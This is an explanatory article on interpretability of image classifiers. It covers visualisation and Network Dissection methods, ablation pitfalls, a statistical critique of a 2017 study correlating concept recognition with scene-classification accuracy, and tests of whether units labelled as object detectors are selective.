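# Does a Convolutional Network's Recognition of Visual Concepts Drive Its Decisions?

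## What it means for a network to recognise a concept and to decide by it

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that learns to sort images into classes from examples that people have labelled. For each new photograph, it computes a score for every class, such as "bedroom", "kitchen" or "ski resort", and outputs the class with the highest score. The network's decision is that class or its score. The network computes the scores through hidden layers of numbers that no programmer chose. Researchers have found that some of these numbers rise and fall with concepts, which are parts or properties of an image that a person can name, such as a bed, snow or a striped texture. A network recognises a concept when its hidden numbers reliably indicate that the concept is present, or where it is.

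A network can recognise a bed in a picture and still use other information to classify the picture as a bedroom, so recognition and decision need separate evidence. Many methods for explaining image classifiers find that a network has recognised the bed and infer, without testing, that this is why it called the picture a bedroom.

### How a convolutional classifier works

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies a network with a typical design. The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and its first layer has 96 filters, each with a 7 by 7 grid of weights for every colour channel. A filter slides across the image, and at each position the network multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch of image resembles the filter's pattern. The sums, arranged by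 position, form a feature map. A unit is a filter together with its feature map.

The network then passes each map through the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). Pooling then shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The first layer ends with 96 maps of 55 by 55 numbers.

Later convolutional layers repeat these operations on the maps below them, so their filters respond to combinations of earlier patterns over a larger stretch of the picture. After five such layers, 256 maps of 6 by 6 remain, or 9,216 numbers. Fully connected layers, in which every number feeds into every unit, turn these into one score per class. A last function, softmax, converts the scores a₁, a₂, … into probabilities that add up to one:

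P(class i) = e^(aᵢ) / (e^(a₁) + e^(a₂) + …)

During training, an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the correct label, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Zeiler and Fergus used 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The labels give only the class of the whole image, so nobody assigns a hidden unit to wheels or fur. Any unit that comes to respond to wheels does so as a by-product of learning the classes.

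### Pictures of what the hidden layers respond to

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run many photographs through the network and collect the ones that activate the unit most. Zeiler and Fergus did this with the nine strongest responses per unit. For one unit in the fifth layer, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common until a second technique, deconvolution, showed that the unit responded to the grass in the background.

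Deconvolution traces one response back to the pixels. The researcher sets every other response in the layer to zero, then works backwards through the network. At each layer, the researcher undoes the pooling by putting each value back where the maximum was, applies ReLU, and applies the same filters flipped, continuing down to the pixels. Zeiler and Fergus saw corners and colour edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth.

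Activation maximisation generates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit, without starting from a photograph. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018), a survey of visualisation methods, describes the procedure. It starts from random pixels and computes the gradient, which is how much the unit's response would change with each pixel while the weights stay fixed. It then shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the response, and repeats these steps until a clear pattern appears. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the same idea to class scores, with a penalty on extreme pixel values. They maximised the raw score rather than the softmax probability, because a class's probability can also rise when the other classes' scores fall.

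A heat map concerns one photograph and one class. Simonyan and colleagues explain the idea with a class score that is a weighted sum of pixels, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but near any given photograph a weighted sum approximates it, with the gradient as the weights. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) moves the calculation to the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps, and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarse map of the regions that raise the score for "cat", and a different map for "dog". Selvaraju and colleagues point out that deconvolution pictures look nearly identical for different classes.

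So most of these pictures show what activates a unit, but not what the later layers do with its response. Heat maps come closer to the decision, but they mark places, and someone still has to judge which concept is there. The pictures can also mislead. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) presents "fooling circuits", additions to a network that make its visualisations show arbitrary patterns while its ImageNet accuracy stays the same. Adding these circuits requires access to the model, so they prove that a visualisation can misrepresent what a network computes, but not how often this happens in ordinary networks.

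Zeiler and Fergus had already found a natural example. They slid a grey square over a photograph of a car and recorded the activity of the strongest fifth-layer unit and the probability of the correct class. The unit responded to the text on the car, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered the wheel.

### Network Dissection: putting a name to a unit

All these methods rely on a person to name the concepts. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced that person's judgement with a score, and *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) refined the procedure. The 2020 version works as follows.

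1. Run a large set of images through the network and record the unit's response at every position of every image.
2. Find the threshold that the response exceeds at only 1% of all positions. (The 2017 version used the top 0.5%.)
3. Enlarge the feature map to the size of the image and mark the positions above the threshold. This is the unit's active region.
4. For each concept on a list, take a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels where that concept appears. In 2017 the masks came from a collection of annotated images called Broden; in 2020 a separate segmentation model drew them, for 1,825 concepts.
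5. Compare the active region A with the mask M over the whole image set, using intersection over union:

   IoU = area of (A ∩ M) / area of (A ∪ M)

6. Give the unit the name of the concept with the highest IoU, provided that this exceeds 0.04.

IoU is 1 when the region and mask coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. The cut-off of 0.04 is low, because two regions of equal size reach it when they share just under 8% of their area. However, the thresholding step caps the score for common concepts. If walls fill 10% of all pixels and the unit is active on 1%, its IoU with walls cannot exceed 0.10, even if every active pixel lies on a wall.

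Bau and colleagues matched unit 150, in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, to airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09. Yet a threshold on the unit's peak response distinguished airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The network was trained on labels for 365 kinds of scene, none of which was "airplane".

Network Dissection is still the standard reference for work of this kind. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists successors that describe units by combinations of concepts or label them automatically with CLIP, a model that links images to text.

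### Present, readable, used

Once units have been labelled with concepts, it is natural to explain a network's decisions by those concepts. Bau and colleagues (2017) hypothesised that the units that emerge stand for concepts the network's task requires. In *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of sixteen kinds of scene, Xie, Sarker and colleagues (2017) wrote that interpretation methods rest on the assumption that recognised concepts are "instrumental in the decision", a link that few had examined.

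The sentence "the network used the bed" combines three claims. The first is that the picture contains a bed, which anyone can check by looking. The second is that an observer could tell there is a bed from a hidden layer's activity alone. The third, and the only one about how the network decides, is that altering the bed, or the hidden activity that encodes it, would change the decision or its score.

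Whether a concept can be read from a layer depends on the decoder as well as the layer. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of what "representation" means across several sciences, notes that with a sufficiently complicated decoder, one could say that the retina represents the identity of objects. Researchers therefore usually require a simple decoder, such as a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the layer's numbers.

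A simple reader can find information that the network ignores. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed this for language models in controlled synthetic tests, where probes could extract a property with high accuracy even when the task did not need it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reported mismatches in both directions between what could be decoded from a vision transformer and what affected its output. This type of network cuts the image into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and collects the answer in one extra token. The network in the study counted black shapes on a grid. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the count from the tokens, and separately copied tokens from the run on one image into the run on another.

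In the final layers, the probes could decode the count from the shapes' tokens with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting those tokens left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, yet a transplant could change an answer of 1 to 2, or 2 to 1. This pattern held over 20 pairs of images. The results show that high probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a transplant to change the answer. They come from one small, non-convolutional model tested on artificial pictures, so they don't show how common such mismatches are in photograph classifiers.

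Bau and colleagues had found a related result in convolutional networks in 2017. They replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 random mixtures of them (a rotation), and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the number can fall this far without changing any of the network's outputs. The mixtures still contain the information about the concepts, so the result applies to single units and does not show whether the network's decisions depend on concepts such as beds or airplanes.

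### A worked example

Imagine a network whose last hidden layer has two detectors. One gives 1 when the picture contains a bed and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for windows. Both are always right. The network answers "bedroom" when this score exceeds 1:

bedroom score = 2 × bed + 0 × window

A dissection of the layer would give both detectors excellent labels, but only the bed affects the decision. Suppose 50 of 100 photographs contain a bed, and windows appear in 40 of those 50 and in 10 of the others. The network classifies 80% of the pictures with a window as bedrooms, and 20% of those without. The window detector therefore predicts the decision rather well, but only because bedrooms tend to have windows. Switching it off changes none of the 100 classifications.

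Switching off a unit in this way, usually by setting it to zero, is called ablation, and it also has a blind spot. Suppose the layer has two identical bed detectors, A and B. The results of ablation depend heavily on how the next layer combines them. The table gives the bedroom score for a picture that contains a bed.

| How the score depends on A and B | Both on | A off | B off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
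| Either is enough: 2 × max(A, B) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| They add up: 2A + 2B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B is idle: 2A + 0B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| They pull against each other: 6A − 4B | 2 | −4 | 6 | 0 |

In the top row, switching off one detector changes nothing, but switching off both flips the answer. Someone who tested units one at a time would conclude that the network makes no use of beds. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination and compares it to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would break even if only one of them had thrown. Mueller recommends testing sets of units, and also switching on units that are normally off. In a picture without a bed, forcing A to 1 raises the score from 0 to 2, which shows that A has an effect. Mueller adds that in real networks the effects of several causes more often add up, as in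 the second row. There, switching off one detector lowers the score without changing the answer, so it helps to record scores as well as answers.

The last two rows follow constructions by Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*. An idle copy recognises beds perfectly but has no effect on the answer. With opposed weights, removing A flips the answer even though B still carries the same information, so a large effect does not show that only the removed unit carried the concept. In image classifiers of increasing width, Casper and colleagues found that the number of units that could be removed without much change to the output grew faster than the network did. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found in a small classifier of handwritten digits that removing two units together did more damage than the sum of removing each alone,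 as one would expect if units back each other up.

### The kinds of test

Researchers have tested the assumption in six ways. Association studies compare how well a network recognises concepts with how often its decisions are right, without changing the network or the images. Image-editing studies delete or cover an object in the photograph and record how the output changes. Ablation studies instead switch off units, or whole directions in a layer. Training studies discourage a network from forming certain units, or retrain only its last layer, and then measure its accuracy. Gradient methods calculate how the score would change if the hidden activity shifted very slightly towards a concept. Surrogate methods use a simpler model to approximate the network's output from concepts alone, and the model's errors indicate how much of the output the concepts leave unexplained.

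## Comparing recognition scores with accuracy across sixteen kinds of scene

In a 2017 association study, Xie and colleagues tested whether a scene classifier is most accurate on the scenes whose objects it recognises best, as one might expect if it decides by the concepts it recognises. They scored how well the classifier recognised the objects in the pictures and compared the scores with its accuracy on each of sixteen kinds of scene. The overall relationship was weak, but it was somewhat stronger when they separated objects typical of a few scenes from objects found almost everywhere.

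### The network and the pictures

The classifier was AlexNet, a 2012 network whose last convolutional layer has 256 feature maps. Xie and colleagues started with a copy trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and trained it further on ADE20K, a smaller collection in which annotators have outlined and named the objects. These outlines serve as the segmentation masks that the recognition score requires.

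ADE20K has more than a thousand scene labels, most of them with few pictures. The study kept the sixteen that had at least 99 pictures, excluding a catch-all class called "misc". Eleven are indoor scenes, such as bedrooms, offices and airport terminals, and five are outdoor scenes, such as streets and snowy mountains. The classes range from 99 pictures of game rooms to 2,038 of streets. The study trained the network on a random 60% of the pictures in each class and tested it on the rest. After 30 passes through the training pictures, the network classified 74.9% of the test pictures correctly. Always answering "street" would have been correct about 27% of the time, because streets make up that share of the 7,590 pictures.

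To measure recognition, Xie and colleagues drew 50 pictures at random from each class. These 800 pictures contained 370 distinct concepts, all annotated objects or surfaces such as walls and floors. The study therefore does not cover textures, colours or lighting, which a network might also use.

The sampling is flawed for the smallest classes. Only about 43 of the 107 airport terminals were test pictures, and game rooms, offices and corridors also had fewer than 50 test pictures each. The samples for these four classes must therefore include training pictures, on which networks usually do better. Xie and colleagues do not say whether they computed each scene's accuracy on the sampled pictures or on the whole test set. If they used the samples, the accuracy for these four classes is probably too high.

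### Scoring a set of feature maps

Network Dissection matches concepts to one unit at a time. Xie and colleagues argue that a layer may represent a concept with several maps together. As an example, they apply a single map from AlexNet to different photographs of cats. In the first photograph, deconvolution suggests that the map responds to the cat's face or fur. In the second, deconvolution shows nothing of the cat, and in another the map does not seem to match any concept. They therefore looked for a set of maps that together cover the object.

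Later evidence supports this choice. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) learned a weighted combination of a layer's maps for each of 682 concepts, then compared it with the best single map on held-out pictures. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination outlined the concept at least as well as the best single map for 75.7% of the concepts. The exceptions were mostly very small objects or concepts with few examples.

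The score of Xie and colleagues works on one concept in one picture. Take a set G of feature maps and trace each one back to the pixels by deconvolution. Add up the results, and let D be the region of the picture where the sum shows activity. If M is the concept's mask, the score is

S(G) = area of (M ∩ D) / area of (M ∪ D)

This score is also an intersection over union, but it is not comparable with Network Dissection's scores. Network Dissection scores one unit over a whole collection of images, while here the set of maps can differ from image to image.

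A layer of 256 maps has 2²⁵⁶ possible sets, roughly 10⁷⁷, so nobody can try them all. Xie and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best single addition at each step:

1. Start with an empty set and a score of 0.
2. Take each remaining map in turn, add it to the set on trial, sum the deconvolutions and compute the score.
3. Find the map whose trial gave the highest score.
4. If that map raises the score by more than 0.01, keep it in the set and return to step 2.
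5. Otherwise, stop and return the set and its score.

Suppose a picture has 1,000 pixels and a bed covers 200 of them. Map A is active on 150 pixels, 120 of them on the bed, so it scores 120/230 = 0.52. Map C is active on 100 pixels, all on the bed but all inside A's region, and scores 100/200 = 0.50 by itself. Map B is active on 80 pixels outside A's region, 60 of them on the bed, and scores only 60/220 = 0.27 by itself. The algorithm takes A first. Adding C leaves the score at 0.52, while adding B raises it to 180/250 = 0.72, so B joins the set. If a fourth map would add 5 new pixels on the bed and 5 elsewhere, the score would rise to 185/255 = 0.725, a gain of less than 0.01, so the search stops with A and B.

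The rule produces small sets whose maps cover different parts of the object. It can miss the best set because it never removes a map and cannot find two maps that help only together.

Xie and colleagues show the result for one bedroom with eight annotated objects. The bed scored 0.802, with a combined region that covered its texture and frame and few pixels elsewhere. A chair scored 0.287, as the maps covered its legs and back but also straight lines and patterns on the wall and floor around it. The stairs scored lowest, at 0.225, because the region missed part of them and covered some of the wall and a door. Over all the concepts in the 800 pictures, the median score was 0.284 and the mean 0.315, and the middle half of the scores lay between 0.174 and 0.429. The chair's score is therefore typical, while the bed's is unusually high.

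### Average recognition and rare objects

For each kind of scene, Xie and colleagues averaged the recognition scores of its concepts and compared this average with the network's accuracy on that scene. They measured the relationship with Pearson's correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relationship. They found r = 0.187. Squaring r gives 0.035, so differences in average recognition account for about 3.5% of the variation in accuracy between scenes.

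Snowy mountains and skyscrapers had the best recognition scores and the best accuracy. Xie and colleagues attribute this to objects that are emblematic of the scene, such as the mountain, which scored 0.562 on average. The skyscraper scenes fit this explanation less well, because the sky scored 0.532, above the skyscraper (0.407) and the building (0.362), although sky is not distinctive of skyscraper scenes. Both classes are also named after an object in the picture, so recognising the object and choosing the class are nearly the same task.

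Airport terminals showed the reverse pattern, with high average recognition and low accuracy. Floors scored 0.585 and ceilings 0.559, and each appeared in at least 45 of the 50 sampled pictures. Armchairs (0.555) and shops (0.548), which are more distinctive of an airport, appeared in only one. Xie and colleagues suggest that the network recognised features common to all indoor scenes, but encountered the more distinctive objects too rarely to connect them with the class.

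They then looked at rare objects, which they call sparse concepts. In every class, most concepts appeared in fewer than 10 of the 50 pictures. For each class they plotted every concept's average recognition score against the number of pictures that contained it, and fitted a straight line. A slope of 30, for example, means that a concept with a score 0.1 higher tends to appear in three more pictures. Streets, skyscrapers and snowy mountains had steep slopes because the objects that appeared most often were also the ones the network recognised best. Bedrooms, hotel rooms and dining rooms, which vary more in style, had shallower slopes. They contain many rare objects, some of which the network recognised well, possibly because it was trained on other scenes that contain them. Chairs, for example, are missing from many bedrooms but common elsewhere.

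Xie and colleagues expected scenes to be easier to classify if they had few rare objects and many frequent, well-recognised ones. The slopes correlated with accuracy at r = 0.444, which the researchers took as support.

### Unique and misleading concepts

Frequent objects can still be poor clues. A wall shows that a picture was probably taken indoors, but it does not help to tell a bedroom from an office. To measure this, Xie and colleagues defined the uniqueness of a concept c as

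U(c) = 1 − (number of scene classes in which c appears) / (number of scene classes)

Walls appeared in 15 of the 16 classes, so U(wall) = 1 − 15/16 = 0.0625. Floors appeared in 12 (U = 0.25), and doors, windows, ceilings, plants and pictures each appeared in 11 (U ≈ 0.31). Of the 370 concepts, 210 appeared in only one class and had the highest possible value, 1 − 1/16 = 0.9375.

Many of those 210 are simply rare, so a second measure, popularity, records how common a concept is within one scene:

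P(c) = (number of sampled pictures of the scene that contain c) / (number of sampled pictures of the scene)

Xie and colleagues hypothesised that recognising unique concepts helps the network, while recognising concepts common to many scenes, which they call misleading concepts, may push it towards the wrong answer. They set a popularity threshold β and dropped every concept that did not exceed it. They used a uniqueness threshold α to separate unique from misleading concepts, averaged the recognition scores of each group for every scene, and correlated the averages with accuracy. They repeated this for values of α and β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.

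They also combined the two averages into one score:

S_syn = (S_unique + 1 − S_mislead) / 2

A scene whose unique concepts average 0.5 and whose misleading concepts average 0.3 gets (0.5 + 1 − 0.3)/2 = 0.6. If the two averages are swapped, it gets 0.4.

The combined score correlated most strongly with accuracy at α = 0.55 and β = 0.4, where r = 0.521. At the same thresholds, r was 0.454 for unique concepts (p = 0.078) and −0.528 for misleading ones (p = 0.036). Each p-value is the probability of a correlation at least that far from zero if recognition and accuracy were unrelated.

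These thresholds are looser than the names suggest. With α = 0.55, a concept counts as unique if it appears in up to seven of the sixteen kinds of scene. With β = 0.4, it must appear in at least 21 of the 50 pictures.

### What sixteen data points can support

The 800 pictures and 370 concepts enter these correlations only as averages, so each one rests on 16 data points, one for each kind of scene. Xie and colleagues give p-values for two of them. The others follow from the standard formula

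t = r√14 / √(1 − r²)

where 14 is the number of data points minus two. For r = 0.187, t is 0.71 and p is about 0.49. For r = 0.444, t is 1.85 and p is about 0.085. With 16 points, a correlation has to exceed 0.497 in size to pass the usual threshold of p = 0.05.

| What varies with accuracy across the 16 scenes | r | p | 95% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average recognition of all concepts | 0.187 | 0.49 | −0.34 to 0.62 |
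| Slope of frequency against recognition | 0.444 | 0.085 | −0.07 to 0.77 |
| Recognition of unique concepts | 0.454 | 0.078 | −0.05 to 0.78 |
| Recognition of misleading concepts | −0.528 | 0.036 | −0.81 to −0.04 |
| Combined score | 0.521 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.81 |

The intervals come from Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√13 here. They are so wide that the overall correlation of 0.187 is compatible with both a moderately negative relationship and a strong positive one. If the true correlation were 0.4, a study with 16 scenes would detect it only about one time in three, and a study would need about 47 scenes to detect it four times in five. ADE20K does not have that many classes with at least 99 pictures.

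Only the last two rows pass the significance threshold, and their p-values are too low because Xie and colleagues tried roughly 400 pairs of the thresholds α and β and reported the pair with the highest combined correlation. In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) call this circular analysis, which means using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. They also simulated pairs of unrelated variables. With 15 data points, the correlations that were significant by chance were roughly 0.5 to 0.75 in size, compared with 0.2 to 0.25 with 100 data points. The correlations of 0.521 and −0.528 are therefore about the size of a false positive in a sample this small.

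The hypotheses have a similar problem. The idea that some concepts mislead the network came from the airport terminals, which are also one of the 16 points used to test it. The hypothesis about rare objects came from the same plots as the slopes.

The direction of the results, however, did not depend on the chosen pair of thresholds. The correlation for unique concepts was positive over most of the grid, and the correlation for misleading concepts was negative for most settings when uniqueness was below 0.7. This makes it less likely that the result came purely from selecting favourable thresholds. But neighbouring settings share most of their concepts, and all of them use the same 16 accuracies, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between separate experiments. A permutation test could have estimated how often chance alone produces a combined correlation of at least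 0.521. It would shuffle the accuracies among the scenes, repeat the whole grid search and record the best combined correlation, thousands of times. Xie and colleagues do not report such a test.

Even a reliable correlation could have another source. Makin and Orban de Xivry show that pooling two groups that differ on both variables can create a correlation, even if the variables are unrelated within each group. The sixteen scenes fall into two groups, eleven indoor and five outdoor. Concepts shared by many scenes are mostly parts of rooms, and a network may confuse a hotel room with a bedroom because the two look alike, however well it recognises the walls. If indoor scenes had both higher scores for these concepts and lower accuracy, a negative correlation would appear even if recognising the concepts had not caused any errors.

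### What a high recognition score means

For every object in every picture, the search algorithm uses the true outline to select the best-fitting maps out of 256. The score therefore measures how well the layer's maps can outline a bed when its location is already known. Recognition in the usual sense also requires that an observer who has not seen the outline could tell from the hidden activity that there is a bed. The study never runs the search for beds on pictures without one, so it cannot count false alarms.

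The selection starts over with each picture, so the scores for the beds in two different bedrooms may come from entirely different maps. The network's later layers apply the same weights to the same maps in every picture, so they cannot choose maps this way. Fong and Vedaldi avoided this problem by fixing one set of weights per concept and scoring it on new pictures, where a poor combination scores badly.

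There is a case for fitting each image separately. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, also use the mask to fit a combination of maps to each image. They reason that a network may represent nearby and distant cars differently, and that one combination for all cars would average out the difference. But they also study how the combinations vary from image to image, whereas Xie and colleagues report only the overlap, so it is unclear whether any stable group of maps represents beds.

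The scores also lack a baseline. If the combined region D covered the whole picture, its intersection with the mask would be the object itself and their union would be the whole picture, so the score would equal the object's share of the area. A ceiling that fills 30% of a photograph would score 0.30, above the study's median, without any recognition, while an object that fills 2% would score 0.02. This advantage for large surfaces may partly explain why floors, ceilings and skies scored so well. Xie and colleagues do not report running the same search with masks taken from other pictures or on an untrained network, which would have shown how much of a typical score comes from the search itself.

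Comparison with an untrained network is especially important here because the score relies on deconvolution. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) applied deconvolution to VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network, with random weights. The resulting image reproduced the fine detail of the photograph. They attribute this to pooling, because deconvolution reuses the positions of the maxima, which carry information about the picture. In a small random network without pooling, deconvolution produced only noise, and adding a pooling layer made the photograph visible.

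The trained VGG-16's convolutional layers filtered out some parts of the picture, so the recovery was partial. The finding may not carry over in full, because Nie and colleagues started from the scores for whole classes, while Xie and colleagues started from single feature maps. But it does mean that the shape of a bed in a deconvolution can come from the photograph as well as from anything the network has learned about beds. Nobody has measured how much of the bed's score of 0.802 an untrained AlexNet would reach.

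### From accuracy to decisions

Xie and colleagues report in their abstract "evidence that concept recognition impacts decision making". "Impacts" implies causation, but an association study cannot distinguish a concept that drives the output from one that merely accompanies it, as the window detector does in the worked example.

Other causes could raise recognition and accuracy together. The network trained on about 1,220 pictures of streets and only 59 of game rooms, and more examples could improve both the maps for a scene's objects and the classification of the scene. The number of pictures cannot be the whole explanation, because snowy mountains had some of the best results with only 132 pictures in total. Learning to tell a class apart may also cause the network to form good maps of its objects, instead of good maps improving accuracy.

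Accuracy is also a poor substitute for the decision, because recognising a concept can lead to a wrong answer. If a network recognises the bed in a hotel room and therefore answers "bedroom", the bed has determined the decision, but the study would record good recognition with low accuracy. So neither a weak nor a strong correlation between recognition and accuracy shows whether the network uses concepts.

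Class averages also hide differences between individual pictures. Skyscraper scenes may have higher recognition scores and accuracy than game rooms, even if the network classifies game rooms with well-recognised objects no more accurately than other game rooms. Recognition and accuracy could also be clearly related within every class but not across the class averages. Comparing correctly and incorrectly classified pictures of the same kind of scene would have used all 800 pictures and kept differences between indoor and outdoor scenes from affecting the result.

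The interpretation has another weakness that more data would not fix. Xie and colleagues infer that a concept helps the network when its recognition goes with higher accuracy, and misleads the network when its recognition goes with lower accuracy. They count both as an influence on the decision, and they attribute the weak overall correlation to the mixture of helpful, rare and misleading concepts. Little except correlations near zero in every group could have counted against the hypothesis.

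The article's conclusion is more careful than its abstract, describing a weak relationship overall and a moderate positive correlation for unique concepts. For future work, Xie and colleagues planned to find out which feature maps are necessary to represent each object, and to look for recognised concepts that could explain common misclassifications. They also proposed covering up rare objects in the pictures to see how the classification changes, a kind of intervention the study lacks. They wanted to trace how recognition affects the activity of later layers, and to develop a measure of how much recognition matters for the decision.

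### Whether anyone has repeated the study

No published work appears to have repeated the correlations with another network, another set of scenes or thresholds fixed in advance. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, cite the 2017 study as showing that feature maps and concepts may not match one to one. They still assume a one-to-one match in their own method, which approximates a convolutional network with logical rules about which maps are active.

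Sarker and Hitzler, who also worked on the 2017 study, later turned to labelling hidden units. With Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), they trained a newer network on ten kinds of ADE20K scene and examined the 64 units of a fully connected layer near the output. For each unit, a reasoning program searched about two million categories derived from Wikipedia and arranged in a hierarchy, looking for one that fits the pictures that activate the unit and excludes those that do not. They used so many categories partly because anyone using a short list has to assume that people have picked concepts that suit the network, which Dalal and colleagues call "an as-yet unfounded conjecture". The same objection applies to the 370 annotated objects in the 2017 study.

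Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated this labelling procedure on ten kinds of scene from another image collection, SUN2012. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of the web images found for it activated the unit. They confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 units, compared with 19 in the ADE20K study. The two studies used different networks as well as different images, so the comparison does not show which change made the difference. They measured how units respond to images, but not how those responses affect the network's output. Bau and colleagues (2020) came closer to measuring that effect when they removed units from a network trained on Places365 and measured how much accuracy it lost on each kind of scene.

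## How well the labels given to units fit, and whether a better fit goes with better predictions

A label from Network Dissection stays the same from picture to picture, unlike the sets of feature maps in the 2017 study, so researchers can check it on other pictures. A unit labelled "bus" should respond to most buses and to little else. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) measured how often such units miss their object or respond without it. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for labels that fit better and tested whether a network is more accurate when its well-labelled units are active.

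### Precision, hits and false alarms

In 2015, Zhou and colleagues called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 pictures that activated it most showed the same object. This share is the unit's precision. Gale and colleagues approximated precision by the largest share of the top 60 pictures that came from one ImageNet class, and compared this with measures that also take account of pictures that activated the unit less strongly.

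Suppose a unit "fires" when its response exceeds some threshold. A hit is a picture of the object that makes the unit fire, and a false alarm is a picture without the object that does so. Then

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

hit rate (also called recall) = hits / all pictures with the object

false-alarm rate = false alarms / all pictures without the object

specificity = 1 − false-alarm rate

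informedness = hit rate + specificity − 1

Informedness is 1 for a unit that fires for every picture of the object and for no other picture, and 0 for a unit that fires equally often with and without the object.

A unit can have high precision for a concept and still miss most instances of it. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 pictures show a monarch butterfly, and 57 of the 60 pictures that activate a unit most strongly are monarchs. The unit counts as a monarch detector, although those 60 pictures leave out the other 943 monarchs. Lowering the activation threshold captures more monarchs but also includes many other pictures.

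| Threshold | Monarchs above it | Other pictures above it | Precision | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 pictures | 57 | 3 | 95% | 5.7% | 0.003% | 0.057 |
| Lower threshold | 850 | 9,900 | 7.9% | 85% | 10% | 0.75 |

At the high threshold, the unit misses 943 monarchs. At the low threshold, more than nine out of ten pictures that make it fire show something other than a monarch. Precision over 60 pictures cannot reveal either problem, because 60 pictures contain at most 6% of a class of 1,000.

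### Units that passed as object detectors

Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They recorded the responses of 5,210 units in the last convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers after it, fc6 and fc7.

Many units looked highly selective by the usual measures. In fc7, 14 units had a precision above 0.9, and 1,487 had a class selectivity above 0.9, meaning their average response to one class was far higher than to the others. The two measures often gave conflicting results. Unit 31 in fc7 had the highest class selectivity of any hidden unit (0.94), but only 11 of its 100 strongest responses were to pictures of a single class.

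Unit 1199 in fc6 resembles the unit in the example. Of the 60 pictures that activated it most strongly, 59 showed monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98, but the collection contained 1,241 monarchs, so the hit rate at that threshold was only 5%. At the best threshold its informedness was 0.82, but almost all the pictures above that threshold showed something else. The unit did not respond to 72 of the monarchs. Since the study used only correctly classified pictures, AlexNet identified those 72 without any signal from the unit that supposedly detects them.

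The highest informedness was 0.91, for unit 3290, which also responded to monarchs. Gale and colleagues report a false-alarm rate above 99% for this unit, but that figure is the share of the pictures activating the unit that are not monarchs. A false-alarm rate is the share of non-monarch pictures that activate the unit. By their own counts, the first share is at most about 98% and the second is at most 9%. The first can be so much larger because the collection has about 580 other pictures for every monarch.

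Gale and colleagues also asked what share of a class activates a unit more strongly than every picture from every other class. The highest share was 8%, for monarchs and unit 255 in fc7, which had a precision of 0.97. They accept that how selective a unit must be to count as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology, but argue that the term suggests more selectivity than this. In their view, a unit such as 1199 responds to some unidentified feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes.

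To test newer networks, they took 49 units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, another convolutional network. The test set contained 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 300 of which showed buses. In VGG-16 trained on Places365, the two best units each had an IoU of 0.15. Almost every bus picture activated them, but so did 64% and 49% of the other pictures, respectively. Of the 100 pictures that activated each unit most strongly, 45 and 53 showed buses. In GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the bus unit with the highest IoU had no buses among its top 100 pictures. None of the 49 units had more than 58 buses in its top 100.

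These results show that the labels are unreliable guides to what a picture contains, but not that they are arbitrary. Only 0.3% of the pictures showed buses, so a unit with 53 buses in its top 100 had about 175 times as many as expected by chance. ImageNet also gives each photograph a single label, so the test would wrongly count a photograph labelled "traffic light" as a false alarm even if it contained a bus. Network Dissection's masks avoid this problem because they mark every annotated object.

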